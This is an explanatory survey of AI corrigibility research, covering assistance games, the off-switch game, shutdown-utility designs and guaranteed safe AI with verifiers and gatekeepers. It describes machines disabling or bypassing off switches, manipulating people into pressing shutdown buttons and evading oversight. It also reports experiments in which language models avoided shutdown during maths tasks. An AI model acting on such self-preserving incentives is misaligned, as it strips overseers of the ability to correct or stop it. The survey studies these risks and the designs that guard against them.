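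The basic game assumes that asking a question doesn't reduce the payoff, and this assumption matters most when the machine is confident. If the chance of the −60 outcome in the example is 1% instead of 30%, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 60 = 39 and waiting is worth 39.6, so Δ falls from 18 to 0.6. If getting an answer reduces the payoff by 1, because the person is asleep or the opportunity is passing, the machine should go ahead without one. The person may well want this over many such plans, but it means that nobody gets a chance to stop the rare disasters.

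Another condition is that the machine in the game can learn more about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, gather information from them, and only then decide.

Designers can't avoid these conditions by making the machine as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the machine choose using its own rough estimate of U, the person gained most if the machine's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Exaggerated uncertainty gave the machine a stronger incentive to wait but made it worse at picking plans worth proposing. The loss grew steeper as more plans became available, which is discouraging for machines that would have millions to choose from.

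This approach deals directly with one of the four kinds of human error, the misstated objective, because the machine treats any request as evidence rather than the final word. The basic theorem assumes that mistaken choices and wrong shutdowns don't happen. Designers can still make errors too. If they give the machine a prior that rules out any harm from the plan, B is zero and the machine gains nothing by consulting anyone.

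### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games. Most had about ten possible goals or fewer and were set on small two-dimensional grids where the person might want lemons or gemstones. One obstacle is computation, because a machine that plans under uncertainty has to consider how each action might change what it knows as well as what it might achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had eased the problem by proving that the machine needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, rather than the whole history of the game. Even so, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out as the games grow.

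In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a much larger problem, a game set in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person wants a particular house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

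PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house from a known plan. When it couldn't see the plan, most of its early placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, and how promising the situation is. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, then uses these estimates to try out sequences of moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

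One attempt to make PPO work shows why the shared payoff matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it places, which makes its successes and failures easier to detect. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by keeping the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

Training also requires a model of how people behave, because the assistant practises with a simulated partner for far longer than any volunteer would. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models. Those that assumed people pursue the goal almost optimally built far too quickly, finishing at least 96% of the house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Models based purely on imitation were too slow, at 13 to 18%. The best model that combined imitation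 with some planning reached 44%, and the final assistant trained with it.

They then compared this assistant with two others, modelled on ordinary commercial practice. One resembled the autocomplete in programming tools and acted when it was confident of the person's next move. The other went on to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on model answers. With the simulated person, the results were:

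| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also tested the assistants. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert. On average, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

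The assistant treated a correction as information about the goal and changed its plans, though nobody had directly programmed it to do so. This is a modest form of the behaviour Russell hopes for. But the conditions suited the theory. Participants saw a transparent blueprint of the finished house laid over the game, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and a misplaced block was easy to spot and undo. The assistant also had no off switch to protect or disable. The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers at a scale most researchers had thought impractical, but it leaves the safety argument largely unchanged.

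### Learning to cooperate, with a guarantee

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will find a good solution. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in 2026 and co-authored by Russell, gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof. In the paper's setting, a person and an assistant play a short game repeatedly. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so their actions must both earn reward and convey meaning.

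Finding the best pair of policies is hard because there are so many pairs. With ten possible preferences and ten actions on each side, the person and the assistant each have 10¹⁰ policies, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. The algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result. Provably, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless RP = NP, which would mean that two classes of computational problem are equal. Few experts expect that to be true.

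Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only about as fast as T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it. Both averages shrink towards zero as play continues.

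The guarantee holds only if the person follows a prescribed algorithm, recomputing a recommended policy every round, which no one does at home. The assistant may use any of a broad family of learning methods, but it must learn the actual reward after each round, and the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins. This last condition excludes an assistant whose behaviour changes what people want, and the paper also proves that there are basic limits to what anyone can guarantee without it. Even when the conditions hold, guaranteeing 63% of the best joint result does not guarantee that the person benefits. If the best pair of policies would earn 100, an assistant that delivered 63 would meet the guarantee even if the person could have earned 80 with an assistant that did nothing.

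### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small stack. Of the two possible shapes, A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants A, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A. The person puts a block at the side. The robot models the person as an expert working alone, who would certainly do this if they wanted A and would do it half the time if they wanted B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts on top instead, the probability of B rises to 1 and the robot completes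 B. The person cannot get A built whenever the prior for A is below one third.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that its partner considers how it will interpret each move. A partner who wanted B would start on top, because that rules out A at no disadvantage to the partner, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot can therefore identify the goal from one move, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever the person can signal each goal with a distinct action at no disadvantage to themselves. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of actions available to the person and to the robot.

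Here a robot is correctable if people can always steer it to the goal they want, and the expert-watching robot is not correctable in a game with two shapes and two blocks. But with the new method, if a person who wants B casually puts the first block at the side, as a good builder might, the robot becomes certain that they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that earlier work had raised this kind of concern, and reply that their robot at least responds more to what people do. They tested the method by calculation, without human participants, and it doesn't yet handle cases where one move could signal several goals.

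### Assistance games for language models

Developers have largely trained the language models behind AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judge answers and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this rewards deception, because raters can be fooled, and that judging one reply at a time gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant.

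They outline an alternative but have not built it. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a written description of a task would replace θ. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and the assistant would have to discover it. At the end, another model would read the description and decide whether the assistant had done the task. Over a long conversation, a clarifying question could be worth the extra message. In a programming version, the assistant would have to pass tests the simulated user couldn't see, so it would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

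This would remove the reward for fooling the user, but it would also replace the person's true payoff, which the theory uses, with the judge's verdict. An assistant capable enough to find what the judge overlooks would gain by exploiting it, so the developers would again be training a machine on a fixed objective that might not be what people want.

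## Machines built to accept correction whatever they have learned

In the off-switch game, a machine doesn't disable its off switch because it can learn from the person's decision whether to use it. Some researchers think this reason is too fragile to rely on, because it disappears once the machine has nothing left to learn, and a faulty machine may become certain of the wrong answer. They would design the machine separately to accept correction, whatever it believes about people's preferences.

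### When there is nothing left to learn

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues doubted early on that uncertainty about preferences would be enough to make a machine accept correction. Suppose programmers build a machine to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain how to do so. The machine has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but because it is uncertain only about which drug to use, it also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

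A machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, calls this general problem "fully updated deference". *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a machine that has wrongly concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour they want.

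As an invented example, suppose the machine values paperclips in people's favourite colour at 100 and those in any other colour at nothing, and the favourite is equally likely to be red or blue. If the machine picks a colour now, it expects 50. If people switch it off, they will fill the universe with other things, many of them in their favourite colour, which the machine values at 60. Accepting shutdown is therefore better than picking now. But the machine could also keep people away from the switch, find out their favourite colour and then start production, which is worth almost 100. The basic off-switch game leaves this option out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. A machine that foresees the option has reason to protect itself from the beginning, while it is still uncertain about the colour.

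The essay includes Russell's objections and replies from MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that the machine could become certain about paperclips only if its designers had given every other preference a prior probability of zero. He added that even a prior that excludes the exact truth may do little harm. If it includes something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best possible utility, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Russell also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself a plan, so the machine should propose it and let people refuse unless it is certain that the plan is harmless.

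Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of collecting, which can happen long before the machine is certain. He expects any learning rule that anyone can now write down to settle on something far from what people value. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the machine off, but if the programmers had left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

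The disagreement is mostly about how wrong the machine's final estimate is likely to be. Russell's 0.1% measures lost utility, and a small omission from a description of someone's preferences can cause a large loss. For example, a robot cook that knows everything about a diner except a nut allergy can still kill the diner.

### A plus sign for a minus

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) calculated how a programming mistake affects an assistance-game machine. The person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine can follow a safe plan worth 1, or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one machine out of ten, the reward function has a plus sign in place of the minus. The faulty machine calculates the risky plan's value as 2 or 54, so it always chooses that plan, whatever the person recommends and however much it has learned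 about θ. In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% contribute at most 1.45, so the average is at most −1.05 and the person would be better off without the machine.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine can ignore it, because the faulty machine calculates that it would lose by stopping. If engineers wire the machine to stop on command, the person can recommend the safe plan and press the switch when the machine starts on the risky one. This yields 1 from each sound machine and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But when Carey adds a route that bypasses the switch, the faulty machine takes it and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because the sound machines then shut down too.

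Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior does the same damage. A machine also can't be relied on to detect its own faults. Under an earlier proposal, a machine would obey for a trial period while checking how well it could predict the person's orders, and would defer permanently if it predicted them badly. Carey's counterexample is a machine that records a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order perfectly, finishes the trial and performs the bad action from then on, so it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

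None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's prior and reward function are correct. But people need a switch most when an assumption like these has failed. Carey therefore wants the switch to depend on as little as possible. It would be a small module that engineers can verify, that overrides the rest of the machine, and that the rest of the machine has no reason to remove. Carey thinks such a system could feasibly be described within an assistance game, which would combine the two approaches.

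### Is the problem likely to arise?

Thorstad (2026) defends Russell's approach in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. When someone urgently asks a machine to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. A machine that ignored it would have to be badly confused about what people want, or care little about it, and Thorstad argues that nobody has shown such machines to be likely. A machine that sometimes disobeys won't necessarily cause a disaster, just as a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner won't necessarily eat them. Carey's faulty machine is confused in this way, but the 10% in the example is an assumption.

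Experiments have settled little so far. In one that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to comply, o3 and GPT-5 almost always did, but Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the avoidance disappeared, so unclear instructions seem to explain much of it. But these experiments tested 2025 models on harmless sums, so they are weak evidence about how capable machines with a wrong objective would behave.

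### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues reduced the design problem to a machine with a shutdown button and a normal utility function that may be flawed. They set five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other machines, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
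5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal utility function.

Penalties for deception or disobedience, like Russell's tax laws, leave the incentive to look for loopholes in place. Soares and colleagues would rather remove that incentive. They compare adding penalties to installing a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. In the paper's example, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An ordinary AI would have to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to try.

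In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the machine receives its normal utility N if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a shutdown score S, which is high when it shuts down properly, plus a balancing payment f. The payment depends on the machine's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

For example, if normal work is worth 50 and a proper shutdown scores 1, adding 49 to the shutdown score gives the machine 50 in either case. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine will shut down when someone presses the button and will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

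Unfortunately, the machine will not give up anything to keep its shutdown working either. Suppose it is writing control software for cranes on a building site. With a stop function, normal work is worth 50 and shutdown scores 1. Without it, normal work is worth 50.1 because the machine saves a little time, but the cranes would keep running after a shutdown, which scores −1,000. The balancing amount added to the shutdown score then rises from 49 to 1,050.1, so shutdown still counts the same as normal work. The machine therefore compares only 50 with 50.1 and leaves the stop function out, which breaks the fourth requirement.

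The machine also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange behaviour. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the machine gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It can also build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average utility without a press is 10. The balancing payment raises the utility with a press to 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm. A machine that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after every disappointment to make people press it.

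Even a perfect formula would need a definition of shutting down. A machine in charge of a building site might endanger people if it stopped everything at once, but parts of the machine could have to keep running for days to dismantle its work safely.

In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson drop the third requirement and make shutdown the machine's goal. If such a machine escaped human control, it would press its own shutdown button instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine with an incentive to be shut down but no access to the button might manipulate people into pressing it, or do harm until they did. Goldstein and Robinson consider this risk less serious than it looks.

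### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that the difficulty extends beyond one formula. In Thorstad's account, the theorem assumes, among other things, that the machine has consistent preferences and no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. Such a machine will prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. A machine that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

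Thornley's proposed solution is to give the machine incomplete preferences. It ranks courses of events that last equally long, but has no preference between a shorter one and a longer one. This differs from indifference, which a small advantage can turn into a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays £10 more, but an extra £10 won't decide the matter for someone who cannot compare life as a nurse with life as a sailor. Carey found that with one simple form of indifference, a trivial reward for bypassing the switch was enough to make the faulty machine bypass it.

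Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained small agents to have such preferences. The agents collected coins on a grid and could postpone their shutdown by stepping on a button. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had, and for choosing long and short games equally often. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, the trained agent averages 50.5, whereas an ordinary agent would choose the long game and get 100. The trained agent still scores as fully useful on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares each result with the best possible for a game of that length. The more a machine could achieve by continuing, the more it loses by having no preference for doing so. How much loss is worth accepting depends on how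 likely machines are to resist shutdown without such training.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps complete preferences but puts deference ahead of the task. The machine's score is a weighted sum of five terms. The weights and the range of the task reward in this table are invented for illustration:

| Level | What the term rewards or penalises | Range | Weight |
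|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | 1,000 |
| 2. Switch access | Penalty for changing the chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 700 |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 | 600 |
| 4. Low impact | Penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could still be met | −1 to 0 | 500 |
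| 5. Task | Ordinary usefulness | −100 to 100 | 1 |

A machine that waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at its task scores 1,000 − 600 − 500 − 100 = −200. A machine that acts alone but tells the truth, has no impact and does its task perfectly scores −1,000 + 600 + 100 = −300. So the worst result of waiting scores higher than the best result of acting alone. This ordering depends on the limit to the task reward. If one plan could earn 5,000, the machine could gain more by acting alone than it would lose by not deferring.

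In general, with weights α₁ to α₅ and a task reward between −B and B, Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty other than zero. The example meets these conditions if c is 0.5. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round is then to wait for approval, leave the switch working, tell the truth, keep impact to a minimum and pursue the task within those limits. The proof doesn't require the person to be rational or well informed. Over several rounds, the fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues holds by construction, because any machine that this one creates inherits the same five terms.

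The drawback is that the machine can't act until someone approves each step, which takes away much of the speed and independence that make machines useful.

Obedience doesn't guarantee benefit either. In one of Nayebi's examples, a person approves everything, including a plan worth −2 to them, and the machine carries it out. To guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average, Nayebi assumes that the person refuses whenever their evidence favours switching the machine off, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average.

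### Learned values and longer tasks

In practice, the machine would have to learn the five terms from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure, meaning that the machine acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact, is at most

C × (control error + 4 × model error)

The control error is how far the machine's policy falls short of the best one. The model error is the largest error in the learned total score. C shrinks as the weights satisfy the three conditions by wider margins. In the example, C is 0.032, so with a control error of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the chance of failure is at most 0.032 × 0.3, or about 1%.

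However, the large weight on deference also magnifies mistakes in measuring it. An error of 0.01 in that term becomes an error of 10 in the total, and the upper limit on the chance of failure rises to 128%, which rules nothing out. The model error must also cover every possible situation, including those developers never tested.

Longer tasks weaken the guarantee further because the formula gains a multiplier that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3, this multiplier reaches about 73,000 after ten rounds. Choosing suitable weights is enough only if the discount factor is below a threshold of at most one third, meaning that the machine values reward in the next round less than a third as much as reward in the present one. For machines with higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests capping rewards. The multi-round guarantee of net benefit is weaker still,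 because it requires the expected task reward in every safe round to equal the maximum possible reward. The formula then allows no learning errors.

### Checking a machine that someone has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five terms, and Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, someone could build a machine that runs that program and disobeys only if it finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such machines will disobey could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is unsolvable. Nayebi's result, which is related to Rice's theorem about what programs do, rules out a universal checker but still allows proofs about particular machines.

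Checking becomes feasible when it covers only a fixed number of steps. The checker simulates the machine many times and counts the violations, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the machine's description and the number of steps. It can do this without disclosing the owner's code or data. But in Nayebi's proof, the checker passes any machine whose estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. It would normally pass a machine that disobeys in 1% of runs, even though one such run could be the disaster people wanted to rule out.

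### Uncertainty, incomparable options and absolute priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) draws on both assistance games and the work on shutdown. In its version of the off-switch game, the machine learns a person's utility function from examples of that person's choices.

First, the machine must represent its uncertainty about that function. A machine will stay under a rational person's supervision even if it doesn't, but Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the person makes mistakes, the machine will stay under supervision only if it models its uncertainty. This requirement excludes systems that produce a single best guess, as standard neural networks do.

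Second, people must be able to say that they cannot compare two options. The raters who help train language models, for example, often must pick the better of two answers. A rater who finds one answer kinder and the other more accurate may choose differently on different days. The machine will treat the reversals as mistakes, and it has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make many. Benavoli and colleagues propose that it learn several utility functions for the same person, such as one for kindness and one for accuracy. In Thornley's proposal, by contrast, the machine has the incomplete preferences, not the person.

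Third, obeying a shutdown order must outweigh any task, however valuable. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means that enough small gains add up to more than any large one, so a sufficiently valuable task could justify evading shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank options by obedience first and use task value only to break ties. The ranking must also depend on the order given, because someone who says "carry on" doesn't want a shutdown. A fixed bonus for shutting down, added to the task's value, can't express this.

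"Requires" in the title is too strong for the third point, because Nayebi gets the same priority from finite weights as long as the task reward has a limit. Soares and colleagues also warn that a machine that gives absolute priority to preserving its shutdown might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### Obeying a mistaken order

These designs mainly protect people who have misstated an objective, because those people can stop the machine and give it a different objective. They also protect against some errors by designers. For example, a sign error in the task reward can't remove deference that doesn't depend on that reward. But a sign error in the deference term would reward the machine for ignoring people.

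The designs do not correct a person's mistaken choices. A corrigible machine carries out a harmful plan if someone approves it and abandons a good plan if someone stops it. A self-driving car that meets the first requirement shuts down even if the toddler inside presses the switch on a motorway. Those who want corrigibility built in accept that the machine will obey some mistaken orders so that the switch still works when the machine is mistaken.

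A machine allowed to ignore obviously mistaken orders could also ignore a correct order to stop. Thorstad, for instance, asks for obedience only when the machine's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The car could then ignore the toddler. But someone has to judge, when the order arrives, whether a catastrophe is coming. If the machine judges this, a faulty machine that doesn't foresee the catastrophe will dismiss the order to stop as another mistake.

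## Machines whose actions are checked against a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that rely on checked proofs about what a machine's actions will do. They try to avoid depending on people to give the right orders or on the machine to judge when to ignore those orders.

The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to give the kind of quantitative assurance that society already expects for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

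### Model, specification and verifier

The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification within the world model, ideally by producing a proof certificate that others can check.

Developers need a world model because most harm happens outside the computer. Without one, they can prove only how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that a driving program tells the car to steer left whenever the camera shows it too far to the right. To prove anything about where the car ends up, they also need a model of the tyres, the road and the wind.

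The model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. For example, if a pedestrian is 6 metres from a car's path and can run no faster than 3 metres per second, they can't reach the path in less than 2 seconds, whatever they decide, so a car that needs 1.5 seconds to pass may go ahead. This proof doesn't assume that the pedestrian is rational, or even noisily rational, which makes it less fragile than the off-switch theorem.

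Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to meet a safety specification completely, unlike the objectives of the standard model. Once the system meets the specification, it has no reason to try to do better. A car that must stay within 10 centimetres of the middle of its lane gains nothing by reducing the distance to a millimetre.

Their paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

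| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
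| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
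| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof that people can read and follow |

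The scales are independent, so level 3 in one column is not equivalent to level 3 in another. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier of level 8 or above, so even very thorough testing would not be enough. For the other two components, the right level depends on the application. Engineers can write accurate models of an aeroplane's controls by hand, but they would probably need machine learning to model an economy. A single system may also combine a rigorous model of its own sensors with a much rougher one of the people around it.

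A level 7 specification would solve the King Midas problem by itself, but it would require a complete statement of human preferences, which Russell regards as unattainable. A level 3 specification is far more modest but often useful. For example, a laboratory machine that provably can't synthesise the DNA of certain pathogens would be valuable even if its specification covered nothing else.

### What a gatekeeper would do

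*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes how the components could fit together. It is the original plan for what is now a £59 million research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper" that keeps an autonomous AI within agreed limits for a particular application.

One application Dalrymple considered was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers would work with an AI to model the power stations, the lines and the demand, and to specify how small the chance of a blackout must be. People would audit the model and the specification. Developers would then train a second AI to run the grid, using a form of neural network that is comparatively easy to verify. A third AI would search for a proof that this controller meets the specification, and a proof checker would have to accept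 the proof before the controller could run the grid.

Afterwards, a monitor in the gatekeeper would compare incoming measurements with the model's predictions, since a mismatch could mean that the proof no longer applied. If it found one, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over, because switching the main controller off without a replacement could cause a blackout. Operators could also let the guarantee expire after a fixed period, such as a week, and verify the system again with new data. This would make the proof easier, because it wouldn't have to cover all future time.

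Nobody has to understand how the AI running the grid works or what its goals are. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a model of a power grid may be simpler than a good controller for it, and people may be able to audit the model even if they can't understand the controller.

A gatekeeper could protect people from several kinds of human error. If an operator orders an action that would black out a city, the gatekeeper blocks it just as it would if the AI had proposed it. It would also block actions that violate the specification because someone misstated the AI's objective. However, errors in the world model or the specification would undermine this protection, and a proof would not reveal them.

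A machine can also meet a safety specification without being beneficial. A limit on injuries would not stop the traveller's car from leaving for every flight at three in the morning, because leaving that early injures nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers could take the specification from an assistance game. The verifier would then have to show that the machine is provably beneficial, but the world model would need to describe how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and the errors people make would matter again.

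### A certificate in one line of arithmetic

A small example shows how a proof can cover an unlimited future. The traveller's car is driving through roadworks, where the narrow lane leaves 10 centimetres to spare on each side. Let x be the car's distance from the middle of the lane in centimetres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Every tenth of a second, the steering removes a fifth of this offset, and wind and bumps push the car by an amount w of at most 1 centimetre in either direction. The next offset, x′, is

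x′ = 0.8x + w, where −1 ≤ w ≤ 1

If x is between −10 and 10, then 0.8x is between −8 and 8, and adding w gives a result between −9 and 9. A car that is within the limit now will therefore be within it a tenth of a second later, and the same argument applies to every later step. So a car that enters the roadworks within the limit stays within it, however long the roadworks are. This holds for every order of gusts, whereas a test drive can try only one order at a time.

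The certificate here is the range from −10 to 10. A program checks that the range includes every starting position, that it contains no forbidden position, and that one step from anywhere inside it ends inside it. Engineers often describe the range with a formula such as x² − 100, which is zero or negative inside the range and positive outside. A formula that passes these checks is called a barrier certificate.

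The range from −5 to 5 also passes if the car starts inside it, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. The range from −4 to 4 fails, because a car at 4 could move to 4.2. If passing lorries can push the car by 3 centimetres, the original range fails too, because 0.8 × 10 + 3 = 11. But if the engineers have wrongly written 1 instead of 3 in the model, the original range still passes and the car may hit a cone.

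Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no firm maximum and only become less likely as they get stronger. A certificate can then bound the probability of failure instead. The certificate is a risk score that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the car has broken the limit, and on average doesn't rise from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale and have proved that its chance of ever reaching 1 is no higher than its starting value. If the car starts with a score of 0.001, its chance of ever breaking the limit is at most one in a thousand. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a University of Birmingham project to extend such certificates to more complicated specifications.

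### Why an untrusted AI can write the proof

It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 × 97 works. The person who suggested those numbers doesn't have to be honest or good at arithmetic. Certificates work the same way. A suitable range is easy to guess for the car, but a power grid has thousands of interacting quantities. Finding a suitable region among all their combinations may be extremely hard, though a program can check a region once someone proposes it.

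Mathematical proofs in general are also harder to find than to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof means searching an enormous space. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro note that a 300-line program can check any proof in Metamath, a system that can express practically all of mathematics, and that the program's running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

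Breaking a proof into smaller parts makes it much easier to find. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. If a good intermediate result splits it into two halves of 20 choices, each half has about a million combinations, for a total of about two million. Language models can help by proposing the intermediate results, as human mathematicians do.

An AI can't mislead people with a false proof, because the checker will reject it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, but never the proof checker. People don't need to follow the proof, which could run to millions of lines, as long as they understand the checker. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient when there is a formal proof.

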